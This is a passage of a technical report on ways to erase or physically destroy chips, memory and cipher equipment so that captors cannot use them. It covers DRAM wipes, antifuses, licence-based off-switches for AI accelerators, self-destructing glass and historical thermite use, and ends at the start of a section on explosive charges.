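CODIC, proposed by Orosa and colleagues, changes the timing of signals inside a DRAM chip. To read a cell, the chip connects it to an amplifier that turns the cell's small charge into a clear one or zero. Normally the two halves of the amplifier switch on together. In one version, they switch on seven nanoseconds apart, which always produces a zero, whatever the cell held before. The chip would do this row by row as soon as it received power, and accept no other commands until it had finished.

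This design would wipe the memory at every cold start, so it does not have to detect a capture. The owner does not expect to find anything in the memory at that point, so a wipe without a capture would do no harm. After a capture, the captor's own computer would supply the power that starts and runs the wipe.

In simulations of an 8-gigabyte module, CODIC wiped the memory 553 times faster than a processor overwriting it with zeros, and used about 1/42 of the energy. It was also 2 to 2.5 times faster than two methods that copy zeros from row to row inside the memory. The extra circuits would add about 1.1 per cent to the chip's area. Encrypting the memory would also stop a cold boot attack, but Orosa and colleagues estimate that it would increase power use by 12 to 17 per cent on a small Intel processor with the memory working at full speed.

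All of the figures for the wipe come from simulation, because Orosa and colleagues used the 136 real chips only to test the PUF. They argue that an attacker could not bypass the wipe by supplying a low voltage or overheating the circuit that detects power, but they did not try either attack. CODIC also does not protect memory that never loses power, so a captor can avoid the wipe by keeping a seized server running.

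A similar design, Amnesiac DRAM, appeared in 2019, between the first public version of CODIC in February of that year and the full CODIC paper in 2021. It is unclear whether any manufacturer has put either design into a product.

### Chips with an erasable design

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the buyer can rearrange by loading a file. Most FPGAs lose the loaded design when the power goes off, so the equipment keeps a copy in flash memory and reloads it at each start. If that copy is encrypted, erasing the key makes the design unreadable.

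AMD offers a monitoring block for its Zynq UltraScale+ chips, which combine an FPGA with ordinary processors. The block monitors the debug port, can receive alarms from elsewhere in the equipment, and can zeroize a key held in battery-backed memory. To protect a product, the equipment maker must integrate the block and supply the coatings and casing.

Erasing an FPGA can hide the design loaded onto it as well as data. A captor who examines an erased one under a microscope sees only the layout of a chip that anyone can buy. As with model weights, erasure doesn't protect the design while the chip is running, or the copies its developers keep. FPGAs are also slower and use more power than chips made for a single task, so they suit a secret radio or radar function better than a large AI model.

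### The chip still works

On a chip with fixed circuits, erasure protects only the stored information. The captor still has a working chip and can read its layout. Better erasure may make the hardware more convenient for the captor, because a module that returns to its factory state is ready for someone else to set up.

A device can be built so that it will not start without a secret. IBM's card becomes permanently inoperative after a full erasure because its start-up software needs the erased data. An AI accelerator could work the same way, and Petrie and Aarne want a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass its controls or extract its keys. But erasing the secret leaves the silicon undamaged, so someone who captured the chip and got past the start-up check could still use it.

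## Disabling or breaking the chip from within

The owner can stop a captor from using an erased chip by damaging its circuits electrically or by breaking the die. Electrical damage takes little energy and little extra material near the chip, but it leaves the circuit layout almost intact for a laboratory to study. Breaking the die can also destroy the layout, but inventors have mostly shown this on small chips that give off little heat.

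### Overloading the circuits

A transistor's gate, the terminal that switches it on and off, sits on a layer of insulation no more than a few nanometres thick. Transistors in advanced chips run at less than 1 volt. A voltage several times higher can break through the insulation and leave a permanent short circuit.

Petrie and Aarne suggest using an electrical surge to disable a captured accelerator. Large capacitors would charge while the accelerator ran normally and, if sensors detected tampering, discharge into critical parts of the chip. The main die would not need to change, so the method could suit accelerators that a data centre already owns. It is still only a proposal and would need testing on each accelerator model. The circuits that protect a chip's contacts from static electricity might absorb part of the surge.

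The surge would have to damage the chip through voltage rather than heat. An accelerator drawing 1,200 watts already produces 1.2 joules of heat every millisecond, which its cooling system removes, so a few more joules would barely warm the die as a whole.

To make a chip useless, the surge also has to ruin something that all the chip's processing blocks depend on. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 nearly identical blocks, and makers of graphics processors routinely sell chips with a few faulty blocks switched off. A surge that ruined 20 of the 192 might leave the captor with a chip that still ran at about 90 per cent of its original speed.

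A broken gate is a flaw a few nanometres wide among billions of working transistors. The wiring above it survives, so a laboratory could still strip the chip layer by layer and trace its design. That matters little for an AI accelerator but much more for a secret radar processor. The surge may also not reach the flash memory elsewhere on the board, so the owner still has to erase the keys stored there.

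### Antifuses spread through the die

An antifuse is a tiny switch that a high voltage closes permanently. It is the opposite of a household fuse, which starts closed and opens when it blows. Chipmakers already use antifuses to store settings that must never change. Petrie and Aarne suggest embedding thousands or millions of them throughout an accelerator and designing the chip to work only when they form a particular pattern of open and closed switches. When the sensors detected tampering, the chip would close many antifuses at once, permanently destroying the pattern it needs to work.

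Antifuses are more predictable than a surge, because the designers decide in advance what each one controls. They also do less damage, leaving the processing circuits and wiring intact, and most of the chip would look normal under a microscope. A captor with the right tools could try to cut and rejoin wires so that the chip ignored the antifuses. The design spreads them across the die because a single repair might be enough if they all fed one checking circuit.

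Closing an antifuse takes a higher voltage than the rest of the chip uses. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that this voltage depends on an external source, which an attacker might disable. An attacker who disabled it before setting off a sensor would keep a working chip.

Antifuses have to be part of the chip's design, so nobody can add them to existing accelerators. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding such a change to all the leading designs would take one to four years. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in the most advanced AI work.

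### The Vermont-Marvell circuit

In February 2024, a team from the University of Vermont and the chipmaker Marvell presented a self-destructing circuit at ISSCC, a leading chip design conference. Tian Xia of Vermont led the work with Eric Hunt-Schroeder of Marvell. The circuit is a physically unclonable function (PUF) inside the chip, based on tiny differences between transistors. Hunt-Schroeder began adding a way to destroy it after reports that researchers had cloned a common type of PUF with a scanning electron microscope, according to *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* (Moore, 2024).

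To destroy the key, the chip raises the voltage on the lines that feed the key-generating circuits to 2.5 volts, although their transistors normally run at less than 1 volt. The extra current pushes metal atoms out of place in the longest wires, an effect called electromigration, until gaps open and the wires stop conducting. The extra voltage also breaks down the gate insulation and short-circuits the transistors. Both effects occur slowly in ordinary chips as they age, and the higher voltage speeds them up. A key circuit that survives one may still fail from the other.

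Unlike the capacitor and antifuse proposals, this circuit has been built in silicon. Hunt-Schroeder's 2025 dissertation, *Enhancing Chip Security With Physical Unclonable Functions And Self-Destruction*, draws on measurements from test chips made with 12-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes. The smaller two are in the same class as the processes used for AI accelerators, so a modern accelerator's transistors do not by themselves rule out using the circuit.

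The dissertation describes damage aimed at the data behind the key, and Marvell describes the keys as self-destructing. The rest of the chip stays intact, and a microscope would still show its layout, so press coverage of a "self-destructing chip" overstates the damage. Hunt-Schroeder told Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, that the damage makes the affected devices inoperable, but the chip becomes useless only if it cannot run without the key.

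A designer could arrange that by encrypting the accelerator's firmware with the key. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker who obtained one readable copy of the firmware could unlock every captured device, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak such a copy. The Vermont-Marvell circuit is therefore better at destroying a secret than at destroying computing power.

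Marvell has also described a less drastic version, in which the owner switches the PUF to a new key and keeps the chip. That would suit a suspected leak or a false alarm, since the old key stops being valid and the owner doesn't have to buy new hardware. Both versions have to be built into the chip from the start. By the autumn of 2024 the inventors had applied for a patent on the self-destructing circuit, but they told Seven Days that they did not yet know how or when it would reach the market.

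### Withholding permission to run

Petrie's embedded off-switch makes a captured accelerator useless without damaging it. The design puts thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip, and each block controls some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as routing data left or right. A block allows that operation only while it has a positive usage allowance, which works as follows:

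1. When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero.
2. Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops the operation.

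Each licence is valid for only one random number, so a captor cannot reuse an old licence. The chip contains only the public half of the authoriser's key, which can check signatures but not make them. Reading the chip under a microscope therefore does not help the captor forge a licence.

Petrie's design needs no signal to switch a chip off, because no signal can reliably reach a chip that someone has shielded and taken offline. Unplugging an accelerator to steal it resets its allowance to zero. An army that seizes a running data centre can keep using the chips until their allowances run out, which might take days.

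Each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging neighbouring circuits. If that took 5,000 alterations, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the chip unharmed, fewer than 1 chip in 100 would survive. Petrie adds that the most common tools for editing circuits are too coarse for the features on the latest chips.

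The owner can undo a mistake with a new licence, which is a great advantage over a surge or an antifuse. But an enemy who steals the authoriser's signing key can also undo the protection, and destroying every copy of that key would permanently disable all the chips that relied on it. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

The off-switch exists only as a design and, like antifuses, has to be built into new chips. It also only prevents the chips from being used. An army that captured a rack of locked accelerators could still read any unencrypted data stored beside them, and might keep the chips in the hope of obtaining the signing key later.

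### Command disable in nuclear weapons

Some US nuclear weapons already have a command disablement system, which a person activates by hand to make the warhead inoperable without an explosion. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* calls this the "non-violent disablement of essential weapons components". The system may be inside or outside the weapon.

Before nuclear weapons had electronic locks, the alternatives were crude. A collection of public sources at Columbia University includes an account of American inspectors who visited an airfield in Germany or Turkey. They found a fully operational nuclear weapon on an allied aircraft, with a lone 18-year-old American sentry in control of it. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, one of the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

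There is good evidence that command disablement went into service. According to a declassified 1988 report posted on the government-records website The Black Vault, planned upgrades would add command disablement to all versions of the B61 bomb, as appropriate for deployment overseas. Sandia, the national laboratory that designs most of the parts in American nuclear weapons, later made a tester for the system, and the Pantex weapons plant in Texas put the tester into use.

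A separate active protection system, also fitted to only some weapons, senses attempts to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. A guard about to be overrun can use the manual system to disable the weapon before anyone touches it, and the automatic system still works if the guard is dead. A faulty sensor can't set off the manual system because a person has to start it. An AI accelerator could have both a manual and an automatic trigger.

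Disablement doesn't have to be permanent for the owner. The Columbia collection quotes a 1987 account of the electronic locks on newer weapons, in which entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock made the weapon inoperative until the weapons plant reassembled it. The American government had such a plant, and a captor presumably did not. Damaging a chip's transistors leaves the owner with no such advantage, because even the manufacturer would replace the chip rather than repair it.

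Disabling a warhead also does not destroy everything of value, since a captor still has its nuclear material and can study its construction. Public descriptions omit which components the system disables and how, so they support the general idea of non-explosive disablement more than any particular method for chips.

### Chips on stressed glass

In 2013 DARPA announced VAPR (Vanishing Programmable Resources) because armed forces were leaving electronics scattered across battlefields, where an enemy could reuse or study them. The agency wanted electronics that worked about as well as commercial products but would physically disappear on command. Honeywell received $2.5 million that December, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Honeywell to investigate transient electronic components able to decompose on demand* (2013). IBM received about $3.5 million the following month.

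IBM planned to attach ordinary silicon chips to strained glass that would break them into powder when triggered by a radio signal, according to DARPA's contract notice, *Vanishing Programmable Resources (VAPR)* (2014). The notice says the difficult part was getting the fracture to pass from the glass into the silicon. It reports no results.

PARC, Xerox's research centre in California, publicly demonstrated self-destructing electronics built on chemically tempered glass, similar to the cover of a smartphone. Tempering compresses the outer layers of the glass and leaves the core under tension, which stores energy in the glass. Cracks cannot easily open in the compressed surface, so the glass is strong in ordinary use. If the surface is damaged deeply enough, the tension in the core shatters the whole sheet. *Transient electronics based on frangible stress-engineered glass substrates* (Chua,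 Limb and colleagues, 2017) describes how the electronics fracture with the glass and the pieces scatter over a wide area.

PARC demonstrated the chip at a DARPA conference in St Louis on 10 September 2015, using a laser to trigger its destruction. Greg Whiting of PARC told FedScoop, in *DARPA's VAPR program*, that the laser switched on a small heater on the device, which broke the glass. A radio message or a chemical sensor could trigger the heater instead. The Register's *This new new chip will self-destruct in less than 10 seconds* (2015) puts DARPA's funding at $2 million. The heater probably accounted for most of the delay of under 10 seconds, since the glass itself shatters almost instantly.

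According to FedScoop, the pieces were no more than 150 micrometres across, about a thirteenth of the NSA's 2-millimetre limit. A 150-micrometre square of modern flash memory could still hold about 28 megabytes, if a laboratory had a way to read it. It is also unclear how much of the demonstration applies to silicon. *Xerox Has Made Disintegrating Computer Chips* (Hackett, 2015) describes circuitry printed on the glass, while FedScoop describes microchips bonded to it. Printed circuits break wherever the glass does, but a thick silicon die might come away in large pieces.

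PARC's patents suggest that stressed glass could work with ordinary chips. In *Transient Electronic Device With Ion-Exchanged Glass Treated Interposer* (2018), the die sits on a fragile glass interposer, a layer that connects it to the package's external contacts. *Stressed substrates for transient electronic systems* proposes using off-the-shelf devices with little or no change to how factories make them. A manufacturer could therefore buy a standard die and package it on stressed glass, but could not easily add the glass to a chip already packaged and soldered to a board.

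### Other ways to break a die

At King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, Muhammad Mustafa Hussain's team put a heater and a layer of expandable polymer under a very thin silicon chip. When heated above 80 °C, the polymer swells to about seven times its original volume and snaps the chip. De Vincenti, writing for the university, reports that this takes less than 10 seconds, but elsewhere in the same article gives the time as a few tens of seconds. The team could change the activation temperature by choosing a different polymer and crack all or part of the chip by changing the heater's layout.

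The KAUST team also connected the device to position, light and pressure sensors and ran it from a battery. This demonstration is more complete than most because it links sensing to destruction. But the heater has to run for seconds. A 5-watt heater running for 10 seconds would use 50 joules, about 5,000 times as much as the key-erasing circuit in the earlier example. A captor would also have much longer to disconnect the battery.

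Draper, an American engineering laboratory, developed a self-destruct method that needs no stored energy. It worked on DARPA's SHIELD programme, which aimed to detect counterfeits by putting a tiny identifying chip, or dielet, inside each genuine component. In *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies*, Freifeld and Chaparala describe etching a pattern into the back of the dielet so that it breaks when someone tries to open, remove or transfer it. In one test wafer 10 micrometres thick, the pattern was 7 micrometres deep, leaving 3 micrometres of silicon in places. Even if the dielet does not break, the change in stress may alter its electrical behaviour enough to make it useless.

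The captor's handling supplies the force that breaks Draper's dielet, so it works even with a flat battery and has no separate trigger to jam. However, it does nothing while the captor leaves it in place and uses the equipment. It must also be weak enough to break when handled but strong enough to survive assembly and years of normal use. That balance is difficult to judge by intuition, and some of Draper's patterns made the die stronger. Draper proposes to stop captors from studying the design of other chips by etching similar patterns under their critical circuits after a standard factory has made them.

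The fastest of these devices comes from LAAS, a French government laboratory in Toulouse. It uses nanothermite, a form of thermite, which is a mixture of metal powder and metal oxide that burns hot enough to melt steel. Its very fine particles or layers make nanothermite react much faster than the bulk thermite used to burn through larger equipment. *Nanothermite based anti-tamping technology* (Sevely, Assié-Souleille et al., 2023) reports destroying a silicon chip in less than 10 milliseconds. The device is designed as an add-on for any chip or memory card, with no need for a special die or package.

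That is roughly a thousand times faster than PARC's glass or KAUST's polymer, and fast enough to matter when someone has already opened the casing. But the result comes from a short conference abstract and covers one chip of about 120 cubic millimetres. An H100's die covers 814 square millimetres and is somewhat less than a millimetre thick, so its volume is perhaps five times as large. Petrie and Aarne list nanothermite as an option for accelerators but call it more experimental than capacitors or antifuses.

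Destroying a chip's design does not require pulverising the whole die, because the transistors and wiring occupy only a thin layer at one surface. The rest is plain silicon that provides support. *Transience mechanisms for secured transient electronics* (Pandey, 2018), a University of Utah dissertation, includes two mechanisms that destroy only the surface features of off-the-shelf chips. Breaking a die into ten large pieces would stop it from computing, but a laboratory could still photograph the pieces and reconstruct the layout.

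The table compares the four physical devices with demonstrated hardware.

| Device | Source of the breaking force | Reported time | Use with existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARC glass | Stress stored in the glass | Under 10 seconds | Standard dies, if repackaged |
| KAUST polymer | Swelling when heated | Under 10 seconds | Dies thinned first |
| Draper dielet | The captor's handling | On handling | Etching after manufacture |
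| LAAS nanothermite | Chemical reaction | Under 10 milliseconds | Add-on to finished chips |

### From demonstrations to equipment

No public evidence shows that any of these four devices, or the Vermont-Marvell circuit, has reached fielded military equipment. DARPA's official programme page, *Vanishing Programmable Resources* (VAPR), lists "deployable technology" as an aim. According to I-Connect007, two years into VAPR its manager, Troy Olsson, pointed to glass strips carrying electronics and small polymer panels that turned directly from solid to gas. DARPA then started a follow-on programme, ICARUS, to develop delivery aircraft that would vanish after landing. Honeywell also worked with Cornell University on a chip attached to a plastic shell that vaporises, which The Engineer's *Technique triggers electronic circuits to self destruct* describes as a possible way to protect data.

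These are research results, and the obvious next steps take the longest. Hussain said the KAUST team still had to demonstrate its method on hard disks, SIM cards and mobile phones. A military buyer would also want to know how often the device fires by accident over ten years of vibration, cold and rough handling, which a conference demonstration can't show. Armed forces rarely publish how they protect their electronics, so they may have fielded something similar in secret, but the VAPR demonstrations are not evidence that they did.

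### The heat of an AI accelerator

A battlefield sensor may use a fraction of a watt, while a B200 uses 1,200 watts. Its two dies have a combined area of about 1,600 square millimetres, so they produce about 0.75 watts per square millimetre, roughly ten times as much as a kitchen hotplate. That could set off a mechanism that relies on temperature, and any material between the die and its cooler could trap the heat.

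The polymer KAUST tested could break a working chip by accident, because it activates above 80 °C and data-centre accelerators can run at about that temperature under load. A polymer with a higher activation temperature would help, but if it were fitted before soldering, it would also have to withstand the soldering heat. Freifeld and Chaparala's soldering process keeps components above 200 °C for about 90 seconds. Raising the activation temperature enough to survive that would make the heater slower and increase its energy use. Fitting the polymer after soldering avoids the problem but requires access to a finished package.

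PARC's glass is less sensitive to steady warmth, because its heater breaks it by heating one small spot. But an accelerator also has hot spots, and it heats and cools whenever its workload changes. The glass and the silicon expand by different amounts each time, which strains the bond between them. Only a test under an actual accelerator could show whether stressed glass would survive years of these conditions. Nanothermite needs much more heat to ignite than a working chip produces, but its makers would also have to show that it survived soldering and years of warmth without igniting or weakening.

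The effect on cooling is easier to calculate. The extra temperature difference across a layer is

heat per unit area × thickness ÷ thermal conductivity.

The table applies this to layers 0.1 millimetres thick, about the same as a sheet of paper. It uses typical conductivities and assumes that all 1,200 watts pass evenly through the two dies.

| Material | Conductivity (watts per metre per °C) | Extra temperature |
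|---|---|---|
| Ordinary polymer | 0.2 | 375 °C |
| Glass | 1 | 75 °C |
| Silicon | 120 | 0.6 °C |
| Copper | 400 | 0.2 °C |

The accelerator already runs at 70 °C, so even a 75 °C rise would be far too much, and it would shut down or fail long before it got 375 °C hotter. To add only 5 °C, a polymer layer could be no more than about 1.3 micrometres thick, which leaves little material to swell and break anything. Petrie and Aarne likewise say that any part of a secure enclosure between the chip and its cooling pad must be very thin and conduct heat very well.

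A designer could put the breaking layer on the side of the die away from the cooler, as in PARC's interposer patent. But in an accelerator, that side carries the power supply and thousands of fine connections to the memory. The glass would have to accommodate them all and still be strong enough to use but able to shatter.

Thickness is a further obstacle, because a die's resistance to bending rises with the cube of its thickness. An accelerator die 0.7 millimetres thick is about 340,000 times as stiff as one of Draper's 10-micrometre wafers. Thinning the die would make it easier to break but harder to cool, since a thick die spreads heat sideways from its hottest circuits. Draper's etched pattern would also make cooling harder, because it cuts into the back of the die, which normally faces the cooler.

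Electrical methods avoid most of this. Antifuses, off-switches and key-destroying circuits are built into the die, so they add nothing between it and the cooler. The capacitors for an overload can sit elsewhere on the board, although they age faster when warm. The owner of an accelerator mainly wants to deny its use to others, so electrical methods are more promising than shattering the silicon, even though a microscope would still reveal the design.

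A cooling failure could also set off a thermal trigger. Nvidia's NVL72 rack contains 72 accelerators cooled by liquid piped directly to the chips. If a pump failed and the temperature rose past the trigger point, every mechanism in the rack could fire at once, destroying nearly $3 million of hardware at $40,000 a chip. Requiring matching readings from several temperature sensors would not help, because all the readings would be correct.

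## Thermite and other burning charges

Armed forces have used thermite to destroy their own equipment since at least the Second World War. Thermite is a mixture of a metal powder and a metal oxide. When it burns, the powder takes oxygen from the oxide, which releases intense heat and leaves molten metal, usually iron. Because the mixture contains its own oxygen, it keeps burning inside a sealed casing, where an ordinary fire would go out.

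Thermite burns hot enough to destroy a chip. The standard American incendiary grenade uses an improved version that produces molten iron at about 2,200 °C, according to *Grenades*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists. Silicon melts at about 1,414 °C and copper at 1,085 °C. Thermite burns without detonating, so no blast wave throws fragments across the room, but the fire can still spread.

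However, thermite is slow. FAS says the grenade burns for 40 seconds, and *SB 742-10153*, a US Army supply bulletin, gives 30 to 45 seconds. Erasing an encryption key is far quicker, so thermite makes little sense for removing information quickly. It is more useful when the owner also wants to destroy the hardware and has about a minute to do it.

Molten iron also flows downwards, so if a drone crashes upside down, the iron may drain away from the chip it should destroy. Iron solidifies at about 1,540 °C, so it can freeze into a crust on thick, cold metal, which slows the flow of heat to whatever lies beneath.

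### Melting a chip under its cooler

The heat needed to melt a piece of material is

mass × (heat to bring each gram to its melting point + heat to melt each gram).

Heating silicon from room temperature to its melting point takes about 1.25 kilojoules per gram, and melting it takes about another 1.8. The die of an Nvidia H100 weighs about 1.3 grams if it is 0.7 millimetres thick, so heating and melting it takes about 4 kilojoules, which an electric kettle supplies in about two seconds.

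But a powerful chip is pressed against metal that carries heat away. Suppose the die sits under a copper heat spreader 60 millimetres square and 3 millimetres thick, which sits under half a kilogram of copper cooler. The table shows how much heat each part absorbs in reaching 1,085 °C, where the chip's copper wiring starts to melt, and 1,414 °C, where the silicon does. The last column includes the heat needed to melt each part.

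| Part | Mass | Heat to reach 1,085 °C | Heat to reach 1,414 °C and melt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1.3 g | 1.2 kJ | 4 kJ |
| Heat spreader | 97 g | 45 kJ | 82 kJ |
| Cooler | 500 g | 230 kJ | 420 kJ |

By the time the silicon melts, the spreader has absorbed about 20 times as much heat as the die, and the spreader and cooler together about 125 times as much. Destroying only the wiring takes less heat in total, but the spreader then absorbs nearly 40 times as much as the die.

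These figures assume that everything reaches the same temperature, which would not happen in a real fire. How close it comes depends on the speed of burning. Heat travels through copper a distance of roughly

√(thermal diffusivity × time),

where the diffusivity of copper is about 1.1 square centimetres per second. In 40 seconds heat can travel about 6.6 centimetres, enough to cross the whole spreader. In the 10 milliseconds that the French nanothermite device needed to destroy a chip, it would travel only about a millimetre. Slow burning therefore wastes heat as well as time.

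A cooler that keeps running makes the chip even harder to melt. An H100 can give off 700 watts, so its cooling system can remove at least 28 kilojoules in 40 seconds, seven times the heat needed to melt the die. Memory chips and small processors without heavy coolers are easier to burn, so a drone's computer may be easier to destroy this way than an AI accelerator, even though the accelerator is worth far more.

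### Cipher machines and bombsights

Thermite suited the equipment it first protected better than it suits chips. SIGABA, the main high-level American cipher machine of the Second World War, scrambled messages with rotors, wheels whose internal wiring substituted one letter for another. An enemy who captured a SIGABA could learn both the rotor wiring and how the machine worked. In Navy tests, a thermite device melted SIGABA's critical components in 97 seconds.

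The Army required these devices for machines it sent overseas, but the Navy banned them aboard ship because of the fire risk. No accidental burning is on record, although some of the Army's destruction charges nearly went off by accident.

Staff who had thermite did not always use it. NSA's *A CBI SIGABA Near-Miss* (2018) describes an alarm in early May 1944 at an American airstrip near Hengyang in China. The code-room staff left after a premature report of Japanese paratroopers, and in the excitement nobody thought to destroy the SIGABA machines. One man grabbed a set of rotors from another system, but he drowned when the group's boat capsized as they crossed the river.

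Army code rooms went on using thermite after the war. Emanuelson, a veteran who served in 1954, recalls in *7774th Signal Battalion* a small thermite device in a wooden box beside each cipher machine. In an evacuation, the staff would have moved the devices to the machines before igniting the thermite. Experienced staff told new operators that a blank key on the keyboard would ignite it, though the key was not connected to anything.

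The Norden bombsight, a mechanical aiming instrument on American bombers, shows why burning could be better than breaking. A bombardier who came down in enemy territory was supposed to shoot its important parts. Bullets would disable it but leave most of the mechanism for the enemy to study, so bombers later carried a thermite device to melt it into a lump. Air University's *Once Top Secret WWII Bombsights See Light of Day* takes this account from a website about wartime airmen, so it is second-hand. The reasoning is still sound, because the bombsight's secret was its design and melting destroys the shape of the parts.

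### A faster fire for codebooks

Paper burns easily, but a closed book lets in little air. *Emergency Destruction of Documents*, a declassified NSA article by Shinn, notes that even a modest-sized book thrown into a fire may be more than half readable an hour later. Petrol, the traditional remedy, makes this worse by using up the oxygen the paper needs.

Shinn and another former chemist worked on the problem during their lunch breaks in a back lot at Arlington Hall, an American codebreaking centre near Washington. They wanted a cheap method that untrained people could use in less than 30 minutes. Like thermite, their method supplied its own oxygen, which came from a salt mixed in with the documents. The salt also formed a molten slag that dissolved the ash, which mattered because print can remain legible on burnt paper.

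A load of documents took between 9 and 18 minutes to burn. Shinn thought destruction was probably assured if the enemy stayed away for the first 10 minutes, because the fire was almost impossible to put out once it was past the halfway point. At its height the fire sent flames 6 to 9 metres into the air, and it threw out half-burnt paper until the chemists added a wire screen.

The same fire destroyed cipher rotors, even in their steel carrying case. The bronze, copper and plastic disappeared into the slag, leaving only the steel frames. The wiring was the secret, so the frames did not need to be destroyed. But the method takes 10 minutes, so it works only when the staff of a post have warning that they will be overrun.

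### Boak's lectures on emergency destruction

By 1981, the methods of destroying equipment had hardly changed, although the equipment itself had changed a great deal. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a series of once-secret lectures for newcomers to the NSA's work, Boak (1981) complained that nearly everyone still depended on incendiary technology from the Second World War. A few sites could afford large machines that shredded components, but chips were often small enough to pass through undamaged.

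Cipher equipment had become very tough. A helicopter crashed in Vietnam and burned until it was little more than slag, yet its NESTOR voice-encryption set worked perfectly after cleaning. An encryption device from a test missile also worked after technicians dug it out of the 8-foot-deep hole made by the impact. The helicopter fire did not involve thermite, so it is not evidence of how thermite would have performed, but it is another reason not to judge the condition of electronics by the wreckage around them.

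Boak attributed the failure of incendiaries against chips to the chips' melting temperature, which he put at about 2,800 °F (1,540 °C). That is unconvincing for thermite, which burns more than 600 °C hotter, and silicon melts below the figure he gave. The heat balance suggests instead that thermite is hot enough but fails because much of its heat never gets into the chip.

The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 tested these methods on about 65 pieces of cipher equipment of seven types, with results ranging from complete success to complete failure. At one site, staff left two types of equipment running with their keys loaded. According to Boak, fire could burn the people using it inside a locked vault, shredders lost their outside power, and smashing a device disabled it but left circuitry that an enemy could reconstruct.

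The greatest success was at the Army's main communications centre in Tehran, which was also the area's depot for incendiary devices. The staff piled their secret material in a shed, covered it with about 300 of the devices, lit them and left. Observers several miles away saw flames hundreds of feet high. Few other posts could have done the same, because it took a depot's worth of incendiaries and destroyed the building. Even then, the NSA could only assume that nothing but slag remained, because no American had been back in the following 15 months.

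That uncertainty was normal. Boak warned that the agency's first judgements about lost equipment were usually wrong, and were too optimistic as often as too pessimistic. Investigators sometimes spent months interviewing witnesses and analysing residue in a laboratory before they decided whether an enemy had gained anything, which is too long for an owner who has to decide within a day whether to replace the keys.

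Fear of fire also left some posts with no incendiaries. Navy ships still could not carry them when North Korea captured the intelligence ship *Pueblo* in 1968. The crew had a shredder, an incinerator, axes, and sledgehammers. They could not throw equipment overboard because anyone who went to the side risked machine-gun fire. Some of the NSA's older electronic devices also floated, which the agency had not expected.

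Boak wanted a button that would destroy the equipment at the last moment without endangering whoever pressed it. The NSA had come close with a project called LOPPER, which put tiny explosive charges in circuit boards. The tests succeeded, but the agency stopped the project because the charges would have raised the cost of a new voice-encryption device and might have delayed it.

A small batch for dangerous posts would have cost more per unit. Boak's rule of thumb was that unit cost fell by 15 to 20 per cent whenever production doubled. At that rate, a batch one sixty-fourth the size of the main order would cost roughly 2.7 to 3.8 times as much per unit, before counting development. By then the agency was working, at low priority, on a resistor buried in the chip that would burn its circuits. The resistor would produce heat inside the silicon, so the heat would not have to pass through a casing.

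### Attempts to burn computer drives

Thirty years after Boak, hackers took up the same problem for ordinary computer drives. Lawson, Potter and Ollam's *And That's How I Lost My Eye* (2011), a talk at the annual hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas, presented several ways to destroy data at the last moment, including projectiles and chemicals. According to ShmooCon's *This Message Will Self-Destruct in 10 Seconds* (2016), the announcement of a later talk, their apparatus had to fit in a space three rack units high, about 13 centimetres. This is demanding because the method has to work beside other people's computers instead of in an open field.

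*And That's How I Lost My Other Eye* (Zoz, 2015), a sequel at the same conference, still focused on hard drives but added solid-state and mobile storage. It compared projectiles, energetic materials and high voltages. The programme entry for *Data Demolition*, a 2017 BalCCon talk on the same subject, set a limit of 60 seconds from the flip of a switch. Its thermal methods included powdered and slurried thermite, a plasma jet and injected oxidising gas.

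These published summaries describe the methods but not the results, so they don't show which drives stayed readable or how long each attempt took. Lawson and colleagues give only one general verdict, that every method carries risk, reward and "near certainty for bodily harm". The line is partly a joke, but it matches what Boak had told his audience about fire in vaults. The thermite grenade burns for 30 to 45 seconds, which is within the 60-second limit, but making sure that nothing readable remains is harder.

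Hard drives and solid-state drives make that difficult for different reasons. A desktop hard drive stores data on spinning platters inside a heavy body, usually of cast aluminium. Melting 300 grams of aluminium takes about 320 kilojoules, nearly four times what the copper spreader in the earlier example absorbs. A solid-state drive is much lighter but may spread its data over eight memory chips. If molten iron ruined six of them, a laboratory might still recover a quarter of the data, unless the owner had encrypted it.

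### Grenades, products and internet lore

The best-documented thermite product in military use is the hand-held grenade. *SB 742-10153* lists its main purpose as supplying intense heat to destroy equipment, and FAS says it can burn through half an inch (about 13 millimetres) of steel. Companies sell similar devices. Global Ordnance's *Thermite Incendiary Grenade* advertises one that can burn through 8 millimetres of steel, and explains that forces use such grenades on their own equipment when capture is imminent.

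A grenade is not strictly a self-destruct mechanism, because nobody fits it to the equipment in advance. Someone has to be there to use it, so it doesn't suit a drone or an unattended sensor. It is more useful to a vehicle crew or a communications post that has some warning.

Secret products may exist, but there is no good public evidence that any armed force now builds thermite into its computer storage. The idea is popular online, however. *Ex-CIA Joshua Schulte Describes His Data/Crypto Hiding Prowess* (Palmer, 2020) quotes an exchange on a cryptography mailing list in which one contributor wrote that only an angle grinder or a furnace could destroy the data on a disk, and another replied that thermite was "almost certainly easier to use". Palmer offered several acres of land and a borrowed fire engine for a trial, and promised to post the videos, but the message cites no test in which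 thermite made a drive unreadable.

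## Explosive charges

An explosive can destroy a chip far faster than thermite because it breaks the silicon instead of melting it. Cracking silicon takes about 3 joules per square metre of crack. Breaking the die of an Nvidia H100 into 2-millimetre squares would open about 5 square centimetres of cracks, which takes less than 0.002 joules, while melting the same die takes about 4,000 joules. An explosion loses nearly all its energy to noise, heat and flying debris, but only a tiny fraction has to reach the silicon.

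### How a blast breaks a die

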